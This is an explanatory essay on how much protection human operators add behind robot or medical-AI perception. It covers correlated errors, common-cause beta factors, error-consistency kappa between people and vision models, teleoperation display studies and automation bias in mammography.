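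In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the formula to a radiologist reading mammograms (breast X-rays) and software that marks features the radiologist ought to examine. In this case, the covariance is over X-rays of differing difficulty.

The correlation between a person's and a machine's judgments of the same picture can be large. In a more recent paper, *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists' assessments with AI scores in three collections of mammograms. Among the cancer cases, the correlations were 0.40, 0.67 and 0.45, and a model that assumed no correlation fitted the results less well.

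One collection allows a check of the product rule. It included 119 images with cancer, which radiologists had read before the AI existed. At one setting, the AI missed 28% of the cancers, and the radiologists had missed 24%. The product rule predicts that both would miss the same 7% or so, but the detection rates that Mastrianni and colleagues report imply about 14%. The radiologists had therefore missed about half of the cancers that the AI missed. Studying a still image is very different from watching a street, so the effect may differ in size for robot operators. For robots, researchers can measure the equivalent with error consistency, which shows whether people and software err on the same images more often than chance predicts.

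### An invented robot and its operator

Suppose a delivery robot meets 95% of its hazards in clear scenes and 5% in scenes degraded by glare, rain or a dirty lens. In clear scenes, the robot misses 1% of hazards and the operator misses 2%. In degraded scenes, the robot misses 40% and the operator misses 50%. The operator watches continuously, and only one of them needs to notice a hazard.

The robot's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295, or about 3%. The operator's is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044, or 4.4%. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.0013 and a risk reduction factor of about 23.

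Multiplying the two failure rates within each kind of scene, then averaging across scenes, gives the true joint rate: 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.0102. This exceeds the product of the two average rates by 0.0089, which is the covariance. The risk reduction factor is 0.0295 divided by 0.0102, or 2.9.

An operator who looks 96% reliable in testing therefore catches only about 65% of what the robot misses. The other 35% is the conditional miss rate, the share of the robot's missed hazards that the operator also misses. It is high because degraded scenes contain only 5% of the hazards but two-thirds of the robot's misses.

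The table shows how different improvements would change the result.

| Change | Robot misses | Both miss | Factor from the product rule | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 1.02% | 23 | 2.9 |
| Operator misses a tenth as many hazards in clear scenes | 2.95% | 1.00% | 37 | 2.9 |
| A separate sensor cuts the operator's misses in degraded scenes to 5% | 2.95% | 0.12% | 47 | 25 |
| Robot misses a tenth as many hazards in clear scenes | 2.10% | 1.00% | 23 | 2.1 |
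| Robot misses a tenth as many hazards in degraded scenes | 1.15% | 0.12% | 23 | 9.7 |

Making the operator ten times better in clear scenes would look impressive in an ordinary test but adds almost no protection. A separate sensor, such as a thermal camera that doesn't share the dirty lens, raises the factor to about 25. Even with that sensor, the operator is a little worse in degraded scenes than in clear ones, so the product rule is still too optimistic.

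The factor also depends on where the robot works. If only 1% of hazards occur in degraded scenes, it rises from 2.9 to 6.3 without any change to the robot or the operator. If 20% do, it falls to 2.2. A company that measured its operators in a dry city in spring shouldn't expect the same factor in a wet one in winter. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials, which include many more cancers than ordinary screening does. They recommend measuring failure rates for each class of case and weighting them by how often each class occurs where the system is used.

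Two classes of scene may be too few. Suppose half the degraded scenes are severe, with the robot missing 70% of hazards and the operator 90%, and the other half are mild, with both missing 10%. The averages are still 40% and 50%, so the calculation above would not change. But the true joint miss rate is 1.6%, and the factor is 1.8, because grouping severe and mild scenes together hides some of the covariance. Calculating a joint rate from separate tests risks this error, which is a good reason to test the robot and the operator on the same scenes and count the joint misses directly.

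### Two ceilings on the operator's contribution

The common-cause fraction, β, limits how much protection the operator can add, even when the miss rates for each kind of scene are unknown. It is the share of the robot's misses whose cause also defeats the operator. The operator can't catch any of these, so if the robot's miss rate is pM, the joint miss rate is at least β × pM. The risk reduction factor, which is pM divided by the joint miss rate, is therefore at most 1/β. If a tenth of the robot's misses come from dirt or glare that also blinds the operator, the factor can't exceed 10, however alert the operator is.

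Real operators also miss some of the hazards they could have seen. If they miss a share h of those, the factor is 1/(β + (1 − β)h). With β at 10% and h at 2%, it is about 8.5. Halving h through better vigilance would raise it only to about 9.2, while halving β through better information would raise it to about 14.5.

The other limit applies when the operator looks only after the robot asks for help. If the robot asks in a share c of its failures, the operator never sees the remaining 1 − c, so the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − c). The factor is at most 2 if the robot asks in half its failures, and at most 10 if it asks in 90%. A request that arrives too late for the operator to act counts as no request. For an operator who is supposed to watch continuously, c is the share of failures that happen while they are looking.

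Yang and Wang's simulated pedestrian detector gave no sign of trouble in any of its failures, so c was zero and the ceiling was 1. The monitor they added caught 29 of the 31 failures, which would raise the ceiling to about 15 if every alarm led to a timely request. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two missed cases.

When both limits apply, the ceiling depends on how much they overlap. Suppose β is 10% and the robot gives no alert in 10% of its failures. The ceiling is 10 if these are the same failures, but 5 if they are entirely different, because a fifth of the robot's failures then get past the operator. Some overlap seems likely, because a bad image can both hide the hazard and prevent the software from detecting that anything is wrong.

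### When the operator sees the robot's answer

The covariance formula requires the operator to form a view without knowing the robot's. In practice, the screen may show boxes around detected objects or a planned path for the operator to approve. Strigini and colleagues faced the same difficulty with radiologists. The intended procedure was to examine the X-ray first and look at the software's marks afterwards, but they doubted that radiologists would always keep the two steps separate. They therefore wrote a different equation, in which the person sees the machine's output and makes the final decision:

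```
P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) · P(machine right)
                + P(person fails | machine wrong) · P(machine wrong)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term covers cases where the person making the final decision overrules a machine that was right, as when a remote operator tells a robot to continue past an obstacle it has correctly detected. The covariance formula leaves out this error because it assumes that a hazard is dealt with if either party notices it.

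Strigini and colleagues then define an index, t(x), for each class of case x. It is the person's failure rate when the machine is wrong, minus the person's failure rate when the machine is right. Within a class, the equation becomes:

```
P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) + pM(x) · t(x)
```

If t is 1, the person is right exactly when the machine is right, so the operator adds no protection. If t is 0, the person does equally well whether the machine is right or wrong. Averaging over all cases again introduces a covariance, now between pM(x) and t(x). The result is worse than the averages suggest if the machine fails most in the situations where its failure most affects the person.

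Their numerical example uses invented but realistic values and divides X-rays into easy and difficult ones. On easy ones, the radiologist misses 14% of cancers when the software is right and 18% when it is wrong, so t, the difference, is 0.04. On difficult ones, the figures are 40% and 90%, so t is 0.5. If 90% of cases are easy, the radiologist misses 18.9% of cancers overall. Cutting the software's misses to a tenth on easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. No improvement in the software can bring the rate below what the radiologist misses when the software is right.

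Using t to score remote operators would be a mistake. A low value isn't necessarily good, because an operator who has stopped trusting the display and ignores it also scores 0. The value also doesn't measure how well the operator would do without the machine, since a wrong mark may be worse than no mark.

A high value is also ambiguous. The display may be misleading operators, or the class may only be mixing easier cases, where both robot and operator tend to succeed, with harder ones, where both tend to fail. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest that "coherence index" is a safer name than "importance index". To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could show some operators a scene with a correct overlay and others the same scene with a wrong one. Experiments on automation bias, including some in mammography, try to measure this kind of influence.

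### Can engineers borrow a value for beta?

Using the 1/β ceiling requires a value for β, which engineers have estimated for industrial equipment for decades. The main international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, lists values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. If these values applied to a robot and its operator, even the highest, 10%, would allow a risk reduction factor of up to 10.

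Field records suggest that such values can be too low even for the equipment they describe. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated betas of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment. An earlier industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. The higher betas lower the ceiling from between 14 and 20 to between 5 and 9. For some types of equipment, one installation had no common-cause failures and another had a large share of them, so an industry average may also be a poor guide to any particular site.

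Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, criticises how the standard estimates β. An engineer answers a checklist about the system's design and operation, and the score determines β. The questions reflect the technology available when the standard was written. They also concentrate on defences in the design, although operational factors appear in railway safety records as the main contributors to common-cause failures. Govardhan Rao considers the resulting estimates often too high, whereas Hauge and colleagues found that oil and gas engineers had been assuming values that were too low. If hardware estimates can be too high in one industry and too low in another, they are an unreliable basis for estimates in robotics.

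β describes how often one cause disables two separate devices, such as two gas detectors on a platform. But a robot and its remote operator often share a single camera, and both can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when nothing is broken. The share of misses they have in common depends on the weather, the streets, the operator's display and the current software version, none of which a checklist about cables and circuit boards would capture.

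In the invented example, hazards that both the robot and the operator miss in degraded scenes make up 34% of the robot's misses. Treating all of them as common-cause failures gives a ceiling just under 3, close to the calculated factor of 2.9. A β of 34% is more than three times the highest value in the standard's range, though the robot in the example isn't especially unusual. An engineer who had used a β of 10% would have expected more than three times the protection.

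### When the robot's software improves

Even a careful measurement of the operator's contribution may go out of date as developers correct the robot's mistakes, because the hazards it still misses may increasingly be ones that people can't see either. In the table above, when the robot misses a tenth as many hazards in clear scenes, the operator's risk reduction factor falls from 2.9 to 2.1, although the robot and operator together are very slightly safer than before.

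This depends on which mistakes the developers correct. If the robot improves tenfold in degraded scenes instead, the factor rises to 9.7. The less favourable pattern may be more likely, because better software can correct a misreading of a clear image but can't recover a pedestrian the camera never recorded. A new sensor could instead help the robot most in degraded scenes.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes programs more reliable but may also make them less diverse, so that more of their remaining failures coincide.

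The mammography data show a pattern of this sort. Mastrianni and colleagues report results for the 119 cancer images at three AI settings, each more sensitive than the last. When the AI missed 28% of the cancers, the radiologists had missed about half of those. When it missed 15%, they had missed about 56% of them. When it missed only 2%, which is two or three images, they had missed them all. But the settings differed only in the AI's threshold, and at the last one it flagged 90% of the healthy images. The results are therefore no more than a hint about which failures would remain with better software.

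Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the idea more directly in a driving simulator. They saved a driving neural network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. A separate program, the safety monitor, checked for obstacles with a lidar that the driving network didn't use, and braked if it detected an imminent collision. The researchers replayed the trips that ended in a crash and counted how many crashes the monitor prevented.

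Without the monitor, the second version of the network crashed 0.50 times per kilometre in ordinary traffic, and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. The monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's, so its risk reduction factor fell from about 4.2 to 2.3, although the monitor had not changed.

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each drove with the monitor. Under the simple formula, a robot that gets no worse in any kind of situation can't make the combined system less safe. The fifth version must therefore have caused more of the crashes that the monitor couldn't stop, even as it avoided many others.

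The decline was uneven. Between the first and second versions, the network's crash rate in ordinary traffic fell by almost half, while the monitor remained just as effective. The simulated cars also drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the results as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is on real roads. The monitor was a program, and a person could do better by learning how a new software version behaves, or worse by paying less attention as the robot makes fewer obvious mistakes.

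If a company counts its remote operators as a safety layer, measurements made with an older version of the robot may overstate how much protection they provide with a newer one. Terrosi and colleagues estimated the crash rate for the fifth version of the driving software by assuming that the monitor was as effective as it had been with the second. Averaged over all traffic levels, the estimate was 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual rate was 0.174. They conclude that developers need to assess the driving software and its monitor together each time the software changes. The same would apply to remote operators, and each round of testing takes longer as the robot improves, because testers need to collect enough of its misses and these become rarer.

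## Do people watching the robot's video catch what its vision software misses?

People and vision software tend to misread different images, so an operator with a clear picture has a fair chance of recognising a pedestrian whom the software has misclassified. Most of the evidence for this comes from laboratory tests with single photographs. Experiments with video from a vehicle's cameras mostly measure how well people drive rather than how well they notice hazards.

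### Measuring shared errors

Two observers who are each right on 95% of images may err on the same images or on different ones, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show which. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two such observers will both be right or both be wrong on at least 90% of the images, even if they never err on the same one.

Error consistency corrects for this agreement by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculated it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to compare two people's ratings:

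```
kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if the observers kept their accuracies but erred independently. Kappa is 1 if the two err on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less.

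Suppose a robot and its operator each misjudge 5% of images, with 2% of all images misjudged by both. The robot alone is wrong on 3%, the operator alone is wrong on 3%, and both are right on 92%, so they agree on 94%. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

The operator misses 40% of the images that the robot misses, even though the kappa value may look like modest agreement. This conditional miss rate is eight times what it would be if the two were independent, and it lowers the risk reduction factor from 20 to 2.5. Kappa measures the same dependence as the covariance in the previous section, but on a scale that is harder to translate into missed hazards.

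*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive reading of kappa for two equally accurate observers. Kappa is the share of answers one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if they answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, the operator in effect copies 37% of the robot's answers and errs on 5% of the remaining 63%, which again gives 40%. A smeared lens can produce the same pattern without the operator copying anything.

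### People against neural networks

Geirhos and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people classified line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and two classified ordinary photographs. The researchers compared these answers with those of 16 neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

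On the line drawings and the cue conflict images, kappa between people and networks was close to zero. On the cue conflict images, it was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, compared with 0.331 among people. The networks were much more alike, with a kappa of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain.

The table below applies these scores to two hypothetical observers who each miss 5% of hazards. It is only an illustration, because the original images were deliberately odd and people were more accurate on them than the networks were.

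| Pair of observers | Kappa | Share of the first one's misses that the second also misses | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent observers | 0 | 5% | 20 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 11% | 8.7 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 36% | 2.7 |
| The robot and operator in the example above | 0.37 | 40% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 | 73% | 1.4 |

On these figures, a person gives a far better second opinion than another network does. But even a kappa of 0.07, which vision scientists reasonably call close to chance, more than halves the protection a second observer provides. The loss is greater when errors are rarer. If each observer missed only 1% of hazards, the same kappa would mean that adding the second observer cut missed hazards by a factor of about 13, instead of the 100 expected if their errors were independent.

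In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared which images people and image classifiers find difficult, using small photographs in ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks. Three sets of human labels were 82% to 83% accurate, and thirteen classifiers were 84.5% to 90% accurate. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and people made different ones.

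The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, but people's accuracy on the same photographs barely changed. People were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but more accurate on the photographs the classifiers were least confident about. Pairing a person with a classifier also worked better than pairing two classifiers.

The results were less encouraging when sorted by how difficult people found each photograph. Photographs that people took longer to label, or disagreed about, were also hard for the classifiers. So people can often read a picture that confuses software, though software tends to fail on the pictures that confuse people. This fits the distinction between an image that software misreads and one that is itself bad. The human labels also contained many errors, some of them probably careless. Random slips coincide with a machine's errors only by chance, so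 they can make people look more independent of software than a careful operator would be.

### Have newer models become more like people?

Vision software has improved enormously since 2020, which could have made its errors more or less like people's. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models in *LAION-C*, using six artificial distortions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. They also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people, and were well ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object. Yet kappa between people and the models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

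Models trained on images together with text come closer to people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that these vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors across mild and severe distortions, but none of them agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. They tested versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old, so the result is weak evidence about the large multimodal models of 2026. Image generators can also be adapted to recognise objects. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Google's Imagen, adapted this way, made the most human-like errors recorded up to then, though its agreement with people was still substantially lower than the agreement between people.

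Greater accuracy doesn't reliably make vision software more like human vision. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks that, as their ImageNet scores rose, came to rely on different parts of an image than people do, although special training could reverse this. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) used charts instead of scenes and found that every model tested had error patterns clearly different from people's.

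Some changes to images make the software's errors more like people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring images before giving them to existing models set a new record for error consistency on a standard benchmark. This suggests that software normally uses fine detail that people ignore or can't see. If so, a shared out-of-focus lens may also make the robot's errors more like the operator's, though the experiment didn't test that.

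*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) trained four small vision-language models on people's actual answers, including the wrong ones. If someone mistook a bear in a degraded picture for a dog, the model was trained on "dog". In a separate experiment, when a person was wrong, these models chose the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than models trained on correct labels. The effect is small, but a robotics company that trains its perception software to imitate people, perhaps to make it more predictable, may make the software's errors more like the operator's, leaving the operator less likely to catch them.

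Some models now err more like people than the networks of 2020 did, but people still agree with one another much more than with these models. None of these measurements covers the perception software in a robotaxi or delivery robot, which combines many frames and often several sensors.

The kind of error that remains may matter more than the average similarity. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared models that describe pictures in words. Older models sometimes recognised the people in a scene but left them out of the description. Newer multimodal models seldom did this. An operator could easily have corrected this mistake. As it becomes rarer, poor images may account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

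### When a low kappa is misleading

Kappa is easiest to interpret when both observers are about equally accurate. Suppose a robot misses 1% of hazards and a tired operator misses 20%, including every one that the robot misses. The operator adds no protection, but the two agree on 81% of hazards, against 79.4% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.08. Anyone who looked at kappa alone might conclude that the operator was nearly independent.

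Published comparisons have this problem too. In the silhouette experiment that Geirhos and colleagues reanalysed, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%. At those accuracies, kappa couldn't exceed about 0.56 even if the networks missed every image that people missed. Klein and colleagues found that earlier work had often compared people and models whose accuracies were far apart, which lowers kappa. They still concluded that people agree more with one another than with models, but many differences between models were too uncertain to support a ranking.

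Kappa can also be low because nobody can see anything. In the data that Xu and colleagues used, the most severe distortions reduced people to guessing among the 16 categories, and kappa between them dropped sharply. Two people who guess at random are each wrong about 94% of the time. Because their errors are independent, kappa is zero, yet each still misses 94% of what the other misses. In thick fog, an operator's errors could likewise be independent of the robot's, and the operator would still catch few of the robot's mistakes.

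Xu and colleagues found that people and models could agree closely on which low-contrast images they got wrong, even though they gave different wrong answers. On a road, that difference may not matter, because a robot that mistakes a pedestrian for a post and an operator who mistakes the same pedestrian for a shadow may both decide to keep going. Fog lowers contrast in much the same way, so this result is probably more relevant to remote operation than the near-zero scores on cue conflict images.

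Small tests give imprecise estimates. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for kappa still spanned about 0.2 after 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to lower accuracy to about 75%. A robot and an operator who each err on 5% of scenes are 95% accurate, so in 1,000 ordinary scenes the robot would miss only about 50 hazards. If the operator missed 20 of those, the measured conditional miss rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%.

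### Judging a scene through a vehicle's cameras

In the photograph tests, each picture has one main object and the viewer only has to name it. An operator must find the hazard in a busy, moving scene, judge how far away it is and decide whether it matters. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), which compared people and a detector searching for armed figures in pictures, distinguishes search errors, in which the person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, in which the person looks at it but misjudges it.

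Most of the kappa research concerns recognition, which sharper video may improve. But an operator who never looks at the left-hand kerb will miss a child standing there, however sharp the video is.

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) compared people and software on images from a vehicle's camera. When the best detectors of the time were set to find about 95% of pedestrians, they made ten times as many errors as people did. Detectors have improved a great deal since. Because people and detectors were compared at the same share of pedestrians found, the extra errors were false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have found the pedestrians that the detectors missed.

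Experiments with live video are usually about driving. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) asked 18 people, mostly university students with little experience of remote operation, to drive a car-sized electric vehicle around an obstacle course about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. Each person drove the course once with three camera views, once with a 3D view built from lidar, and once with a front camera image beside a lidar view from above.

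The combined display did best. Participants finished faster with it, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). They rated its usability at 77.9 out of 100 and their workload at 34.6 out of 100, where lower means less effort. Kuczma and colleagues conclude that this display maximises safety margins, which seems too strong. The participants had practised as long as they liked on a course with fixed obstacles, in good light. The experiment shows that they could steer around obstacles they knew were there, but gives little evidence of whether they would have noticed a child stepping out from behind one of the parked cars.

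An earlier experiment by Boker and Lanir comes closer to testing what people notice. According to Kuczma and colleagues, its 150 online participants watched without driving, and a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to detect. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a view from above can make it easier to position a vehicle between two obstacles while hiding the face, posture or head turn that would show a driver someone is about to cross.

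The lidar displays also removed points near the ground to avoid clutter, using a filter from Autoware, an open-source automated-driving software package. Such a filter may remove a low obstacle along with the road surface. If a robot's own perception used the same filter, the obstacle could be missing from both the robot's perception and the operator's lidar view.

### Resolution, distance and time

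The cameras in that experiment each spread 960 pixels across about 84 degrees, so one pixel covered roughly an eleventh of a degree. Normal eyesight can resolve about a sixtieth of a degree, so someone standing where the camera was could have seen detail about five times finer. An adult 50 metres away would have been about 22 pixels tall in the image. The vehicle's team had positioned its sensors mainly for automated driving, with the cameras only 60 centimetres above the ground. At that height, the bonnet of a parked car can hide a child whom a driver would see over it.

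These are limits of the camera, so they also affect any software using the same images. Many robots carry sharper cameras, but compression removes some of the detail, and the tests by Donnelly and colleagues don't provide a miss rate at each level of compression. The photograph experiments do vary blur, noise and contrast systematically. Xu and colleagues found that people often coped with severe blur better than models did. That is encouraging for an operator watching blurry video, but naming a blurred object is much easier than finding one in traffic.

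A flat image also makes distance harder to judge. Researchers usually study this by having people steer through tight spaces. In *In-Device Feedback in Immersive Head-Mounted Displays for Distance Perception During Teleoperation* (2022), participants drove a small ground robot between cardboard walls, over a narrow bridge and into parking spaces, while the experimenters counted collisions and timed each run. This is a sensible way to compare displays, but participants knew they had to avoid the walls, so a collision usually meant they had misjudged a gap rather than failed to notice an object.

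Even with a good picture, people need time to understand a scene they have just joined. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed participants videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the other cars. Participants needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. In field trials by Scholtz and colleagues (2004), remote operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when a semi-autonomous vehicle reported that its planned route had failed. When the vehicle signaled that it needed help but couldn't give a cause, they took 162 seconds.

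Those delays are tolerable for a vehicle waiting at the roadside, but not for one about to crash. They also suggest that an operator who has to discover an unexplained perception error will be much slower than one answering a specific question.

### Remote video and direct sight

The clearest way to measure how much the video link impairs hazard detection would be to show the same hazards to people in the vehicle and to people watching its cameras. Kuczma and colleagues compared three remote displays, but nobody drove the course by direct sight, so their best display may still be much worse than looking through a windscreen. Comparing displays also cannot show whether a remote operator would satisfy the British code of practice.

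Remote driving with a safety driver on board could provide this comparison. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed real drives in Las Vegas, where a safety driver could intervene. The researchers looked for harsh driving events, reasoning that these make an intervention more likely. Such events can show that a remote driver braked too late or turned too sharply, but not that the remote driver never noticed a cyclist who happened to get out of the way. A log of every hazard the safety driver saw, matched against what the remote driver noticed, would be more useful here.

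Small samples make even the existing comparisons hard to interpret. Kuczma and colleagues list eight earlier experiments with real vehicles. Only three report the number of participants, which was eight in each case. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tested virtual reality for remote operation in simulation, using people who had driving licences but no training as operators. The researchers also checked whether people who took part in more than one of their studies performed differently. They calculated that this check would miss a real difference at least 80% of the time.

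Trained operators may do better than these volunteers because they know the display and its blind spots. They may also do worse after several uneventful hours, an effect that a 45-minute experiment is too short to detect.

### Testing people on the robot's misses

None of these experiments gives the conditional miss rate for a working robot and its operators. The photograph tests show that people and software can interpret the same pixels differently. This is a good reason to expect an operator to recognise the pedestrian whom a detector has labelled a statue, but the tests can't show how often that will happen on a particular street. The driving experiments show which displays help people control a vehicle, but they didn't use obstacles that the vehicle's software had already missed. Mastrianni and colleagues' analysis of mammograms is a closer match in this respect, because it shows how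 many of the AI's misses the radiologists had also missed.

A robotics company could run the equivalent test with its own recordings. It would collect scenes in which the robot missed a hazard, using another sensor or a safety driver's report to identify the hazard. It would then play these scenes to operators at normal speed on their usual display, mixed with uneventful scenes so that the operators didn't know when to expect trouble. Using 500 of the robot's misses instead of 50 would narrow the uncertainty around a 40% miss rate from about ±13 percentage points to about ±4.

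The company could then give the same recordings to people who have unlimited time and can pause and zoom in. If the operators miss a pedestrian whom these viewers find, better training or a better display might help. If neither group finds the pedestrian, the video didn't contain enough information. The share of the robot's misses that neither group finds would be a measured estimate of β, the common-cause fraction.

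## Do operators repeat the robot's mistakes when they are shown its interpretation?

In the photograph experiments, people judged each image without knowing the software's interpretation. Remote operators often do know it, because their screen shows boxes around detected objects, labels or a planned path on top of the video. These overlays can make the operator's errors depend on the robot's even when the camera image is good. The best measurements of this effect come from clinicians reading X-rays, so its size may be different for robot operators. Experiments with remote operators are newer and have focused mainly on how much correct overlays help.

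### How a display steers the search

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, traces the term to a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flight, which divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by holding a robot back for a pedestrian it falsely detected. This usually causes only a delay. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an operator overlooks a real pedestrian because the robot drew no box around them.

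A bright box draws the eye to one part of the picture and leaves less time for the rest. Once operators are used to boxes, a missing box suggests that nothing is there. A proposed path becomes the default, because approving it takes less effort than working out another. A yes/no question narrows the search, so an operator who is asked whether the cones close the left lane can answer correctly without noticing a cyclist on the right. Good experimental evidence supports the point about missing boxes, but the points about paths and questions are mostly inference.

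In interactive path planning, one of the methods that Majstorović and colleagues review, the software uses a map of occupied ground to compute many possible paths, groups similar ones and offers the operator the best of each group. If the map lacks a fallen branch, every path offered may run over it, so even a careful operator can choose a bad one. Motional's and May Mobility's agents, who approve or replace the vehicle's plan, face a similar temptation to look at the plan before the street.

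Operators may repeat the robot's mistakes even when they see plain video beside the overlay. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which students monitored simulated aviation instruments with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

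### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues measured how clinicians' decisions are affected when a computer aid misses something. The aid marked features on mammograms, and clinicians were meant to examine each X-ray before looking at the marks.

Twenty breast-screening clinicians read 60 cases with a computer's output and decided which patients to recall for more tests. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the computer missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and marked nothing on the other nine. The researchers originally planned no comparison group because they only wanted to estimate how often people fail when the computer fails. But the clinicians caught so few cancers that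 the researchers recruited 19 other clinicians to read the same cases without the computer's output.

| Type of case | Cases | Correct decisions with computer output | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

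Overall, clinicians who saw the computer's output recalled 52% of the cancers, and those without it recalled 68%. The table implies that clinicians who saw the output missed about 61% of the 20 cancers that the computer missed, and those without it missed about 43%. If the clinicians were a safety layer behind the computer, seeing its output would have cut their risk reduction factor from about 2.3 to 1.6.

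Even the clinicians who never saw the marks did much worse on the cancers that the computer missed, which means many of those cancers were hard to see. The index t(x) has the same ambiguity. Six experienced clinicians later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and from their comments the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, the gap for unmarked cancers was still large, at 33% against 54%.

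The researchers added the second group afterwards, so they could not assign clinicians to the two groups at random. The group with computer output did 9 percentage points worse even on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, although that difference could be chance. It also recalled fewer healthy patients, so its clinicians may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the 9 points as a crude correction leaves a gap of 16 points for unmarked cancers and only 4 for cancers marked in the wrong place. This may overcorrect, since seeing the computer's output could itself make clinicians more reluctant.

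The computer also missed an unusually large share of the cancers here, two-thirds compared with about a third in an earlier trial where the same clinicians had learned to use it. Nobody told them about the change. Only ten returned a questionnaire about it. Four thought the computer had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

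This makes 52% a poor estimate of ordinary clinical performance, but a remote operator could easily face the same sudden change. A robot that has worked well for weeks may drive into fog or receive a faulty software update, and the operator may see nothing on the screen to indicate that the absence of a box has become a less reliable sign that nothing is there.

The aid is more than twenty years old, and in one evaluation it placed about two marks on each case, most of them false. Modern detectors raise far fewer false alarms, so people have fewer mistakes to repeat but may also have more reason to trust an unmarked picture.

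### Why a missing mark is persuasive

Some of the clinicians may have searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that a clinician might notice something ambiguous, see that the computer had not marked it, and decide it was harmless. Observers recorded some clinicians at work using a missing mark this way, although the aid's label warned against it.

A third possibility is harder to prevent. A clinician who expects a second opinion may need stronger evidence before calling something suspicious. That clinician can follow the procedure exactly and never change a decision after seeing the marks, yet still miss more cancers. A remote operator might likewise dismiss a vague shape, assuming the robot will brake if it is a person.

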